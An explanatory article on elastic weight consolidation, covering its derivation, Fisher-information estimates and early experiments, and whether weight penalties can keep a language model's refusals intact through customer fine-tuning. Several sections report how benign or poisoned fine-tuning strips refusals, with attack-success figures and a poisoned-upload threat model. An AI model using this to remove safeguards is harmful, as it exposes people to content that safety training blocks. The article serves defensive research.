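# The local quadratic approximation behind elastic weight consolidation, and why it fails to protect safety training from targeted updates

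## Fine-tuning, forgetting and safety training

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) trains a neural network on a new task without destroying its performance on an old one. During the new training, it adds a penalty for every weight that moves away from its old value, and the penalty is higher for weights that mattered to the old task. Synaptic intelligence (SI) uses the same kind of penalty but works out which weights mattered in a different way. Both methods date from 2017. Researchers have since tried such penalties on language models, with safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, as the old task.

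A neural network is a large formula full of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. The language models that researchers usually test in this field have between one and eight billion of them. Training starts from a loss, a single number that is high when the network does badly on the training examples and low when it does well. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, giving the direction and steepness with which the loss changes when that weight moves a little. A training step shifts the weights slightly downhill, and the learning rate sets how far. With $\theta$ for all the weights together, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, one step is

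$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta).$$

The gradient at the current weights approximates the change in loss for a small step, but the approximation may fail for a large one.

For a language model the loss comes from probabilities. Given a prompt $x$, the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and so, by multiplication, to a whole answer $y$. The logarithm of that probability is the log-likelihood of the answer. Put a minus sign in front, add up over the training examples, and the result is the usual loss, which Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, write as

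$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

An answer to which the model gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss; an answer at 0.01 adds 4.6.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, normally on a much smaller set of examples. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes the steps as collecting prompts with the answers the model should give, uploading them, starting a training job and evaluating the result. The job lowers the loss on those examples, and this loss has no term for what the model could do before.

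### Catastrophic forgetting and its remedies

Because the fine-tuning loss covers only the new examples, the model's behavior on other inputs can change. This often leads to catastrophic forgetting, the rapid and drastic loss of earlier learning. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) trace the idea to the 1980s. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues guessed that forgetting would be mild because the many small weight changes made for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, trained simple networks on successive datasets and found that even a little new training caused severe forgetting, much worse than in humans.

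Forgetting occurs even when the network has room for both tasks. The same network learns both when it trains on interleaved examples, so weights that serve both tasks exist, but sequential training does not lead to them. Companies still run into the problem. Lorica reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* (2026) that Thomson Reuters began its customisation work with commercial models and fairly simple fine-tuning, and that the target tasks improved while other capabilities deteriorated.

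One remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples of the old task into the new training and adds the loss on them to the new loss. *SPARS* (2026), a paper on continual learning, counts replay among the most effective strategies but notes that it is limited by memory and privacy, since the old data must be stored. According to van de Ven and colleagues, keeping a network from forgetting a task usually takes less data than teaching it the task did.

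Methods that penalize weight change, such as EWC and SI, need no old examples once the old task is over. They keep a copy of the weights from the end of that task, called the anchor weights, and give each one an importance weight that sets how strongly to hold it in place. They then add a quadratic penalty to the new loss, which grows with the square of each weight's distance from its anchor. This makes them attractive to anyone who cannot keep or share the old training data.

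Distillation penalises changes in the model's behaviour rather than in its weights. A copy of the old model runs alongside the new one, and the loss rises when the two differ. The survey *Parameter-Efficient Continual Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes three variants, which compare final outputs, internal states, or the relations between the model's responses to different examples. All of them require a choice of inputs on which to compare the models. Learning without Forgetting, the best-known version, uses the new task's inputs, so it again needs no old data. It works well when old and new inputs are similar, but is not guaranteed to work otherwise. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) points out that distillation also restrains the weights indirectly, because holding the outputs steady limits change in whichever weights strongly affect the old predictions.

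The families overlap. Dark Experience Replay stores old examples together with the old model's raw outputs on them, and trains the new model to reproduce those outputs. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to language models.

Every remedy for forgetting has to trade retention against new learning, since freezing all of a network's weights would prevent both forgetting and learning. Weight penalties have the added problem that they control behaviour only through the weights, which affect it in complicated ways. Van de Ven and colleagues therefore consider it very hard to estimate correctly how important each weight is, and suggest that penalties on the network's outputs may work better.

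### Safety training and refusals

Language models learn a great deal of harmful material from the text they first train on. Safety training then teaches them to refuse harmful requests. Alssum and colleagues used 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests paired with detailed refusals. The other half were harmless requests that looked harmful, included to keep the model from refusing too much. Developers train on such pairs with the loss given above, or use methods that learn from human preferences between answers. With either approach, the model can forget how to refuse when it is trained further. Alssum and colleagues treat this as a case of forgetting, with safety as the old task and the customer's data as the new one.

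The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Researchers give the model a fixed list of harmful requests, and a judge marks each response as unsafe (1) or safe (0). The ASR is the average of these marks and is ideally zero.

The judge, which decides whether each response is safe, is the weak point in measuring attack success rate (ASR). Some studies count a response as safe if it contains a stock refusal phrase, while others use a trained classifier or another language model. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight such judges to the same 1,040 responses, half from each of two Llama models under one kind of attack. The ASR ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, compared with 4.2% and 5.0% by human labels, and two of the judges differed on which model was more vulnerable.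 All eight gave a far higher ASR for a second, much stronger attack. A sixty-point increase in ASR is therefore meaningful whichever judge is used, but a three-point difference between two papers probably isn't.

### Losing refusals to harmless data

Fine-tuning on harmless data can produce jumps of that size. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Meta's safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. Its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and that of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. The ASR of a Llama version first trained on a further 10,000 safety examples still rose from 0% to 59.6%.

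Many customers do not train all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weight matrices fixed, trains two thin matrices for each one it adapts, and adds their product to the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the thin matrices hold 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Their product can still change every entry of the full matrix, because LoRA limits the rank of the update to 8 but does not limit its size.

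With LoRA, Guo and colleagues found almost no harm to the same Llama model after 100 examples (an attack success rate of 2.4%) but a great deal after 5,000 (44.8%). *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage from LoRA training on school mathematics problems, though less than from harmful data. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes the same effect in models that take speech and sound. The fine-tuned audio models could still detect harmful requests but had stopped refusing them. Fine-tuning seems to displace the old behaviour more than erase it in the text models too, since ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after a 100-example fine-tune.

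Kim and colleagues think much of this loss of safety comes from careless training. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, another harmless instruction set, the attack success rate (ASR) was at first about 16%. Adjusting the learning rate, the batch size (how many examples go into each step) and related settings brought it under 5%, with about the same usefulness. They report that a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ is high enough to keep the ASR up however long training runs. Guo and colleagues used this rate for full fine-tuning. It also lowered the Llama model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by nearly 14 points after only 100 examples, which suggests that the training was too aggressive.

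This explanation fits the LoRA result less well. After training on 5,000 examples, the model had lost only about three points on the same knowledge test, yet it answered close to half of the harmful requests. Gentler settings clearly help, but there is no good reason to expect them to be enough for every model and dataset.

There is also no reliable rule for predicting which harmless datasets will weaken safety guardrails. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, find that guardrails weaken more when the new data resemble the original safety data. Kim and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Of their three instruction sets, ORCA was the most similar to a public safety dataset, yet training on 15,000 ORCA examples gave an attack success rate of 0%. However, all three similarities were so close to zero that Kim and colleagues doubt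 they explain much.

### Who controls the training

An ordinary customer fine-tunes a model on harmless data for a harmless purpose, such as building a better tool for sorting support tickets. If this unintentionally weakens the model's refusals, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call it accidental tampering in *TamperBench*. They distinguish it from malicious tampering, where the aim is to remove the safeguards.

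A customer can also upload poisoned data to a provider's fine-tuning service. *Surgery* (2026) uses the standard formal setup, in which a share $p$ of the uploaded examples is harmful, the remaining $1-p$ is ordinary task data, and the provider cannot separate the two. Alssum and colleagues set $p$ to 10% by default in their experiments. The provider runs the training, hosts the finished model and is responsible for its output. It can filter the upload, but *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) notes that a provider may fail to recognise disguised examples, and that filters do not catch data that shift the model without being overtly harmful.

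Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it without going through a provider. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) stress in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can modify such a model however they like and pass on copies that the developer cannot reliably recall. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Defences that act during fine-tuning require central control over it, as Hossain and colleagues observe, and no one has that control over open-weight models.

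Commercial providers do not always have full control over fine-tuning. Customers of Tinker, a Thinking Machines Lab service, supply their own code and loss as well as their data, while the company supplies the training infrastructure, according to *One Year of Tinker* (2026), published by the company. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform, though existing active customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a company notice quoted in the developer forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

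A provider that writes the training objective could add a quadratic penalty for moving the weights away from their safety-trained values. The provider would not need stored safety examples during the customer's training, or have to judge which uploads are harmful. Whether the penalty would preserve the model's refusals depends on when keeping a network's weights near their old values also preserves its old behaviour.

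## How elastic weight consolidation turns an old task into a quadratic penalty

Replay minimises the sum of two losses, $L_A(\theta) + L_B(\theta)$, where $A$ is the old task and $B$ is the new one. EWC tries to minimise the same sum without the old examples, so it replaces $L_A$ with a quadratic function of the weights. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) derives that function from probability theory, using several approximations that each hold only under some condition.

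### From Bayes' rule to a bowl

The derivation starts from a probability distribution over the weights. Before any data, this distribution is the prior, $p(\theta)$. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability that the weights give to the data and so produces the posterior, which is high for weights that explain the data well. When a second dataset arrives, the posterior from the first serves as the new prior. In logarithms,

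$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B \mid D_A).$$

The first term on the right is the negative of the new loss. The last does not depend on the weights, so it does not affect training. (*On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) corrects this term, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote as $\log p(D_B)$, but the error has no consequences.) The middle term contains all the information from the old task. It equals the negative of the old loss, plus the log of the original prior and a constant. The prior corresponds to weight decay, a mild pull of every weight towards zero, and EWC leaves it out. Without the prior, the most probable weights are those that minimise $L_A + L_B$, so Bayes' rule has so far only restated joint training.

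The trouble is that nobody can evaluate $L_A$ at new weights without the old data, and the posterior of a neural network has no formula short enough to store. Laplace's method replaces it with a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, centred on its peak. To find the shape of the bell, write $\delta = \theta - \theta^*_A$ for the distance from the anchor weights $\theta^*_A$ and expand the old loss around them in a Taylor series:

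$$L_A(\theta^*_A + \delta) \approx L_A(\theta^*_A) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the old loss at the anchor and $H$ is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. The first term is a constant and drops out. If the anchor is a local minimum of the old loss, $g$ is zero and the second term drops out too. That leaves $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, a bowl with its bottom at the anchor, steep in some directions and shallow in others. The directions in which the bowl is steep are those in which the bell is narrow, because the old data constrain the weights tightly there.

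The expansion stops at the second order, so the quadratic penalty matches the old loss near the anchor but may be badly wrong further out. According to Huszár, the Gaussian becomes exact under some regularity conditions as the old data grow without limit, but with finite data it tends to be too narrow, so it understates the uncertainty about the weights.

### The Fisher information in place of the Hessian

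For a model with eight billion weights the Hessian has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. It also takes second derivatives to compute, and if the anchor is not exactly at a minimum it can contain negative curvature, which would turn part of the penalty into a reward for moving away. EWC therefore uses the Fisher information, which needs only first derivatives and never has negative curvature:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*_A}(y \mid x)} \left[ \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)^\top \right]_{\theta = \theta^*_A}.$$

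To estimate the Fisher information matrix, we draw an input from the old task and sample an answer from the model's own probabilities. We then compute the gradient of that answer's log-likelihood, take the gradient's outer product with itself to form a matrix, and average these matrices over many draws.

It is not obvious why an average of squared slopes should have anything to do with curvature. The link is an identity that holds for any answer $y$:

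$$-\nabla^2 \log p = \nabla \log p \, \nabla \log p^\top - \frac{\nabla^2 p}{p}.$$

If we average both sides over answers drawn from $p$, the last term becomes the second derivative of the sum of all the probabilities. This derivative is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The right side is then the Fisher information, and the left side is the average curvature of the loss on one example.

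The identity averages over the model's own answers, but the real loss uses the answers in the training data. The two curvatures agree if the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Huszár gives a stricter condition: if the model's predictions on the old task are near-perfect, then $H \approx N_A F$, where $N_A$ is the number of old examples. The factor $N_A$ appears because $F$ is an average over examples and the loss is a sum.

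### The same quadratic as a change in behaviour

There is another way to arrive at this quadratic, and it does not go through the old loss at all. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Between the answers of the anchor model and those of a model with weights $\theta$, averaged over the old inputs, it is

$$D(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x} \sum_y p_{\theta^*_A}(y \mid x) \log \frac{p_{\theta^*_A}(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

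This quantity is never negative, and it is zero when the two models are the same. So it has a minimum at the anchor, and its gradient there is zero whatever the state of the old training. Its second derivative at the anchor is the average of $-\nabla^2 \log p$ over the model's own answers, which is exactly $F$. Close to the anchor, then,

$$D(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top F \delta.$$

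Suppose a model has a single weight, equal to the log-odds of refusing a certain request (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of refusing to the probability of answering). At a weight of 0, the model refuses half the time, and the Fisher information is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Raising the weight by 0.2 makes the model refuse about 55% of the time. The true KL divergence between the two models is 0.00499, and the quadratic approximation gives $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.25 \times 0.2^2 = 0.005$.

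van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, uses this interpretation to explain why the Fisher is a sensible measure of importance: each number on its diagonal measures how much the network's output changes when one parameter changes a little.

### The diagonal and the final loss

The full Fisher matrix is as large as the Hessian, so EWC keeps only its diagonal, one number $F_i$ for each weight. The discarded entries describe how weights act in combination. Without them, EWC penalizes changes to two weights even when the changes cancel out and leave the output unchanged, and it penalizes them too little when they reinforce each other.

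How much the diagonal approximation loses depends on the network. In *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator small enough for its whole Fisher matrix to fit in memory, and compared the matrix with its diagonal. The relative error was close to 1.0, about the same as replacing the matrix with zeros. This figure overstates the problem, because with thousands of weights the off-diagonal entries vastly outnumber the diagonal ones, and the error can be near 1.0 even if every diagonal entry is correct. But the missing entries still matter, because training moves all the weights at once. In *Online Structured Laplace Approximations for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) kept more of them by approximating the curvature in blocks.

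With the diagonal in place, the loss that EWC minimises during the new training is

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2.$$

The penalty strength $\lambda$ replaces the number of old examples, $N_A$, that appeared in the derivation. If the new loss is an average over $N_B$ examples, as it is in most code, $\lambda$ replaces $N_A / N_B$ instead. Kirkpatrick and colleagues made $\lambda$ an adjustable setting that controls how much the old task counts relative to the new one, and in practice people choose it by trying several values.

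Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a set of springs, which is why they call the method "elastic". The gradient of the penalty for one weight is $\lambda F_i(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})$, so gradient descent pulls the weight back toward its anchor in proportion to its distance from it, with $\lambda F_i$ as the stiffness. The weight settles where this pull balances the pull of the new task. The method must store two extra numbers per weight, the anchor and the importance, or 16 billion numbers for a model with eight billion weights.

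### A worked example with two weights

Take a network with two weights, both at 0 after the old task. Their Fisher values are 10 and 0.01, so the first matters a thousand times as much as the second. Assume that the old loss really is the bowl with these curvatures. The new task would like both weights to be at 1, and its loss has a curvature of 1 in each:

$$L_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_2 - 1)^2.$$

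Setting the gradient of the total loss to zero gives the resting place of each weight:

$$\theta_i = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda F_i}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the important weight moves to $1/11 \approx 0.091$ and the unimportant one to $1/1.01 \approx 0.990$. This raises the old task's loss by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 \times 0.091^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.01 \times 0.990^2 \approx 0.046$. With no penalty, both weights would move to 1, raising the old task's loss by about 5.0. The table also includes a stronger EWC penalty and a uniform penalty with the same total stiffness as EWC at $\lambda = 1$, divided equally between the two weights.

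| Penalty | First weight | Second weight | Old-task cost | New-task loss (1.0 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.005 | 0 |
| Uniform, stiffness 5.005 each | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.139 | 0.695 |
| EWC, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.091 | 0.990 | 0.046 | 0.413 |
| EWC, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.010 | 0.909 | 0.005 | 0.494 |

EWC at $\lambda = 1$ beats the uniform penalty on both tasks because it keeps the weight that matters to the old task near its old value and lets the other weight change. It still sacrifices much of the performance on the new task, since the important weight hardly moves. Joint training on both datasets would give the same weights here because the old loss is exactly quadratic and the two weights do not interact, so the penalty equals the old loss. In a real network, the penalty only approximates the old loss, and the approximation is good only if several conditions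 hold.

### The five premises

1. The anchor is a minimum of the old loss.
2. At the anchor, the Fisher information equals the curvature of the old loss.
3. The diagonal of the Fisher, estimated on a sample of old data, captures what matters to the old task.
4. The new task has a good solution close to the anchor, where the quadratic still follows the old loss.
5. Whoever trains the model applies the penalty, and the new task is compatible with the old one.

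Premise 3 covers sampling as well as the missing interactions. In their video game experiments, Kirkpatrick and colleagues estimated the Fisher from 100 small batches of stored experience. Other researchers have since computed it in several ways that give different values.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues base premise 4, that a good solution lies nearby, on the network's size. A large network has many more weights than it needs, and many settings of them perform equally well, so one of the settings that solve the new task probably lies near the anchor. This is plausible for a modest new task. But the argument doesn't establish how near, and we can't tell from the quadratic alone at what distance it stops being accurate.

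Premise 5 has a technical half and a practical half. On the technical half, Wang and colleagues write that EWC implicitly assumes the tasks share a single optimum. *Spiking Neural Networks with Continual Learning for Steering Angle Regression* (2026) says that each task has a set of many valid solutions, and that the sets for two tasks may not overlap. If they do overlap, the penalty can guide training to a solution that serves both tasks; otherwise, it can at best produce a compromise that is worse for each. *Sustainable Federated Continual Learning for environmental monitoring*, a review of learning on distributed devices, cites an empirical comparison in which methods of this kind broke down as the tasks grew more misaligned. The practical half fails for open-weight models, since anyone who fine-tunes one can leave the penalty out.

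### Whether safety training ends at a minimum

Premise 1 looks doubtful for language models. The gradient term vanishes only if the old training ran until the loss could fall no further in any direction, and there is little reason to expect this of safety training. A refusal to which the model gives probability 0.9 still adds about 0.1 to the loss. A network large enough to fit all its examples can usually raise such probabilities slightly, so the loss is still falling slowly when the developer stops training. Developers also often mix refusals with examples of ordinary helpfulness. Even a perfect minimum would then be a minimum of the combined loss, where the safety and helpfulness gradients cancel but neither is zero.

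Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not require the weights to be at a minimum either. In their video-game experiments, they anchored the weights at their values when the game changed, as long as the network had already seen 20 million frames of the game it was leaving.

If the safety loss still has a slope at the anchor, the effect of that slope can easily outweigh the quadratic penalty. Suppose a weight has a Fisher value of 0.01 and the safety loss has a slope of 0.1 at the anchor. Moving the weight uphill by 0.1 raises the safety loss by about 0.01, but the penalty at $\lambda = 1$ is only 0.00005, about 200 times smaller. Moving the weight the same distance downhill would lower the safety loss, but the penalty would be the same.

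Using the KL divergence largely avoids this problem. It has its minimum at the anchor wherever training stopped, so the quadratic approximates the change in the model's answers even when it fails to approximate the change in the safety loss. A provider that is satisfied with the model's current refusals wants the answers to stay the same, so the anchor doesn't need to be optimal. A small divergence also protects refusals. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any outcome on a given prompt, including a refusal, can change by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the divergence on that prompt. In the earlier example, the divergence was 0.005, so the limit is 0.05, which is almost exactly how far the refusal rate moved.

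This interpretation also removes the need for premise 2, because the Fisher is by construction the curvature of the KL divergence, however good or bad the model's predictions are. But the penalty preserves whatever the anchor model does on the inputs used to compute the Fisher, including its mistakes. If few of those inputs are harmful requests, the Fisher values will mostly reflect other behaviour. Premises 3, 4 and 5 are also still needed: the diagonal must approximate the full Fisher well enough, the new weights must be close to the anchor, and someone must apply the penalty to a compatible task. So the missing minimum is a flaw in the textbook derivation, but probably not the main reason to doubt that EWC can protect safety training.

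### The first experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, first tried EWC on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. To make each new task, they picked one random shuffle of the pixels and applied it to every image. Each shuffled version is as hard as the original for a network that treats the pixels as an unordered list, but it needs a different solution. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on three such tasks in turn, without returning to earlier data.

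With plain training, the network forgot the first task as soon as it began the second, and the forgetting got worse with more training and more tasks. A uniform quadratic penalty preserved the first task much better, but the network then could not learn the second properly, much as in the two-weight example. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks and kept the old ones. In a longer sequence of tasks, the researchers compared EWC with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and had been used in earlier work to reduce forgetting. Dropout did not scale to more tasks, while the errors under EWC grew only modestly.

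They also compared the two tasks' Fisher matrices to measure how much the tasks relied on the same weights. When the shuffle touched only an 8 by 8 pixel square in the middle of the image, the tasks relied on similar weights throughout the network. When the square was 26 by 26, nearly the whole image, the early layers used largely separate weights for each task, while the layers near the output were still shared. This makes sense because the tasks arrange the pixels differently but have the same ten possible answers.

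These tasks satisfy premise 5 almost by design. No shuffled image has one correct label under the old task and a different one under the new, so a network with enough capacity can fit both. EWC's success on MNIST is therefore good evidence that it can find a shared solution where one exists, but it provides no evidence about tasks that require different answers to the same input.

In the second, harder experiment, the researchers trained a single network to play ten Atari games, chosen at random from 19 that an ordinary game-playing network could learn to play at human level on its own. The games came in random order, each several times. A score of 0 in a game meant play no better than random and 1 meant human level or above, so the highest possible total was 10. The results are averages over ten sets of games, with four runs for each set.

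Without EWC, the total stayed below 1, meaning the network never learned more than one game at a time. With EWC it learned several, but it did not reach the total of ten networks trained separately, one for each game. To support EWC, the system also guessed which game it was playing, kept a short-term store of recent experience for each game, and reserved a small number of weights for each. Telling it which game it was playing improved the score only slightly, so bad guesses do not explain the shortfall. Kirkpatrick and colleagues instead suspected the importance estimates, after a test with random noise in the weights suggested that the Fisher underestimated the importance of some weights.

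EWC nevertheless became a standard baseline. Van de Ven notes that a large proportion of continual learning studies still include it, although the original paper did not describe the implementation in detail and came without official code.

### Three or more tasks

To extend this two-task derivation to a third task, $C$, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed using two penalties, one for moving away from $\theta^*_A$ and one for moving away from $\theta^*_B$. Huszár showed that this does not follow from Bayes' rule. The weights $\theta^*_B$ already take task $A$ into account, because they were trained with a penalty for moving away from $\theta^*_A$. Another penalty around $\theta^*_A$ counts the data from $A$ twice.

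Applying the Laplace step again, this time at $\theta^*_B$, gives a single penalty at the latest anchor. Each weight's stiffness is now a sum over the earlier tasks, $S_i = \lambda_B F_{B,i} + \lambda_A F_{A,i}$, and the loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = L_C(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i S_i \left(\theta_i - \theta^*_{B,i}\right)^2.$$

The difference appears even in a model with one weight. Suppose tasks $A$, $B$ and $C$ each have a quadratic loss with curvature 1, with minima at 0, 1 and 2. Joint training on all three puts the weight at the average, 1. Sequential training moves the weight to 0 after $A$ and, with the EWC penalty, to 0.5 after $B$. Huszár's single penalty, anchored at 0.5 with an importance of 2, then leads to exactly 1 after $C$. Separate penalties anchored at 0 and 0.5 lead to 0.83, because they give task $A$ three times the influence of task $B$.

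The single penalty also needs less memory, because the running sum of importance weights stays the same size as tasks are added. Huszár gives a version with one penalty per task and corrected anchors for anyone who wants to return to an old dataset and refine its part of the approximation.

The note appeared in 2018 as a letter in *PNAS*, the journal that had published EWC. In their reply, the EWC team accepted that the two forms differ beyond two tasks, and in its title they defended the original penalty as "empirically valid". Both sides can be right because, as Huszár had pointed out, tuning $\lambda$ for each task can partly offset the bias towards early tasks, so experiments with well-tuned values may never reveal it. Researchers still differ on which form to use. Van de Ven uses the single penalty, while *Three types of incremental learning* and Wang and colleagues write EWC with a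 separate penalty for each earlier task.

Customer fine-tuning is often a safety-trained language model's third task, after general pretraining and safety training. The single penalty would hold the model's parameters near their safety-trained values, with importance weights from both earlier stages. A separate penalty anchored at the pretrained values would pull the model back towards its state before it was trained to refuse.

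## How the importance of a weight is estimated

The Fisher information averages over the old task's inputs and over the model's own answers to them. Researchers handle the average over answers in several ways, and van de Ven observes that they rarely report which.

### Exact, sampled and empirical Fisher

To compute the exact Fisher for a weight, take every possible answer to an input, square the slope of its log-likelihood with respect to that weight, and multiply by the probability that the model gives to the answer. Then add up over the answers and average over the inputs:

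$$F_i = \frac{1}{N_A} \sum_{x} \sum_{y} p_{\theta^*_A}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i} \right)^2.$$

The exact calculation needs a gradient for each possible output. That is ten per input for a classifier with ten labels, but often more than 100,000 per position for a language model, which makes it impractical.

The sampled Fisher, the estimate described in the derivation of EWC, needs only one randomly drawn answer per input. The estimate from a single draw is noisy, but it is correct on average. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) applies this method to language data by drawing one piece of text at each position of the answer. The "empirical" Fisher uses only the answer recorded in the training data, regardless of the probability the model assigns to it.

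The three estimates can differ a lot. In the earlier example, the model's single weight is the log-odds of refusing. Suppose it refuses with probability 0.9 and the training data contain only refusals. The slope of the log-likelihood is 0.1 for a refusal and −0.9 for an answer, so the exact Fisher is $0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09$, which is also the true curvature of the loss. Sampling one response from the model gives 0.01 with probability 0.9 and 0.81 with probability 0.1, so this estimate also averages 0.09. The empirical Fisher uses only the refusals in the data, so it is always 0.01, one ninth of the exact value. At a refusal probability of 0.99, it is 1/99 of the exact value.

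Sampling can underestimate a weight's importance, because most of that importance comes from the rare outcome. If the model refuses with probability 0.999, a hundred draws will all be refusals about 90% of the time, and in those cases the estimate will be about a thousand times too low.

Much of the available code computes a fourth quantity. PyTorch, the most common software for training networks, normally returns one combined gradient for a whole batch of examples. Two popular continual learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, square that combined gradient, and van de Ven thinks this is probably the most widely used version. Squaring after averaging can give a different result from squaring each example's gradient first. If two examples have slopes of +1 and −1, the average of the squares is 1, but the square of the average is 0.

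The names are also used inconsistently. Statisticians sometimes use "empirical Fisher" for what machine learning researchers call the Fisher, and machine learning papers sometimes drop the word "empirical". For example, *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) defines the Fisher with observed labels, while *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?* (2026) draws labels from the model, but both call the resulting method EWC.

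### How much the choice matters

van de Ven compared these versions on two standard benchmarks. Split MNIST divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, and Split CIFAR-10 does the same with ten kinds of object in small colour photographs. The network had a separate output layer for each task. Van de Ven trained it for 2,000 steps per task, repeated every experiment with 30 random seeds, and tried a wide range of penalty strengths $\lambda$. The table gives the average final accuracy at the best strength for each version.

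| Fisher computation | Split MNIST (%) | Split CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-10 training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, all old data | 99.12 | 84.91 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 old examples | 98.93 | 84.57 | 668 |
| Sampled | 99.12 | 83.77 | 817 |
| Empirical | 99.12 | 83.28 | 817 |
| Squared batch gradients (128 examples) | 99.11 | 83.38 | 667 |
| No penalty | 85.41 | 69.53 | 627 |

Van de Ven concludes that the exact version is substantially better on the harder benchmark, but the evidence is fairly weak. The gap between the exact and empirical versions is 1.6 points, and their averages have standard errors of 0.65 and 0.77, so chance could plausibly explain it. Using any of these penalties improves the score by about 14 points, much more than the differences between them.

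The stronger finding is that, on Split MNIST, the batched version needed a penalty strength $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version did. Averaging unrelated gradients over a batch of 128 before squaring makes the result about 128 times smaller, which would explain part of the difference. Van de Ven advises against copying $\lambda$ from another paper, since the resulting penalty may be far too weak or far too strong.

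He also advises computing the Fisher exactly on fewer examples if time is short. This takes little compute when each task has two classes, but it is impractical with a language model's vocabulary, where the sampled version is the closest practical substitute.

### The case against observed labels

The usual defence of the empirical Fisher is that a well-trained model's probabilities approach the true frequencies, so observed labels are as good as sampled ones. Van de Ven attributes this argument to Chaudhry and colleagues. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, reply that it holds only if the model can represent the true frequencies and there is enough data relative to the model's size. Large networks usually fail the second condition because they can fit their training data almost perfectly.

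Regression with squared error shows what goes wrong. Write $f_n$ for the network's output on example $n$ and $r_n$ for the error of that output. Then

$$F = \sum_n \nabla f_n \nabla f_n^\top, \qquad F_{\text{emp}} = \sum_n r_n^2\, \nabla f_n \nabla f_n^\top.$$

As the errors go to zero, the Fisher approaches the Hessian, as EWC's derivation requires, but the empirical Fisher goes to zero. Kunstner and colleagues also built small classification problems in which the empirical Fisher was badly wrong even at the minimum and with plenty of data. The models classified at least 85% of examples correctly, so good performance doesn't guarantee that the approximation holds. The empirical Fisher doesn't save computation either, because using the recorded label takes as much computation as drawing one from the model.

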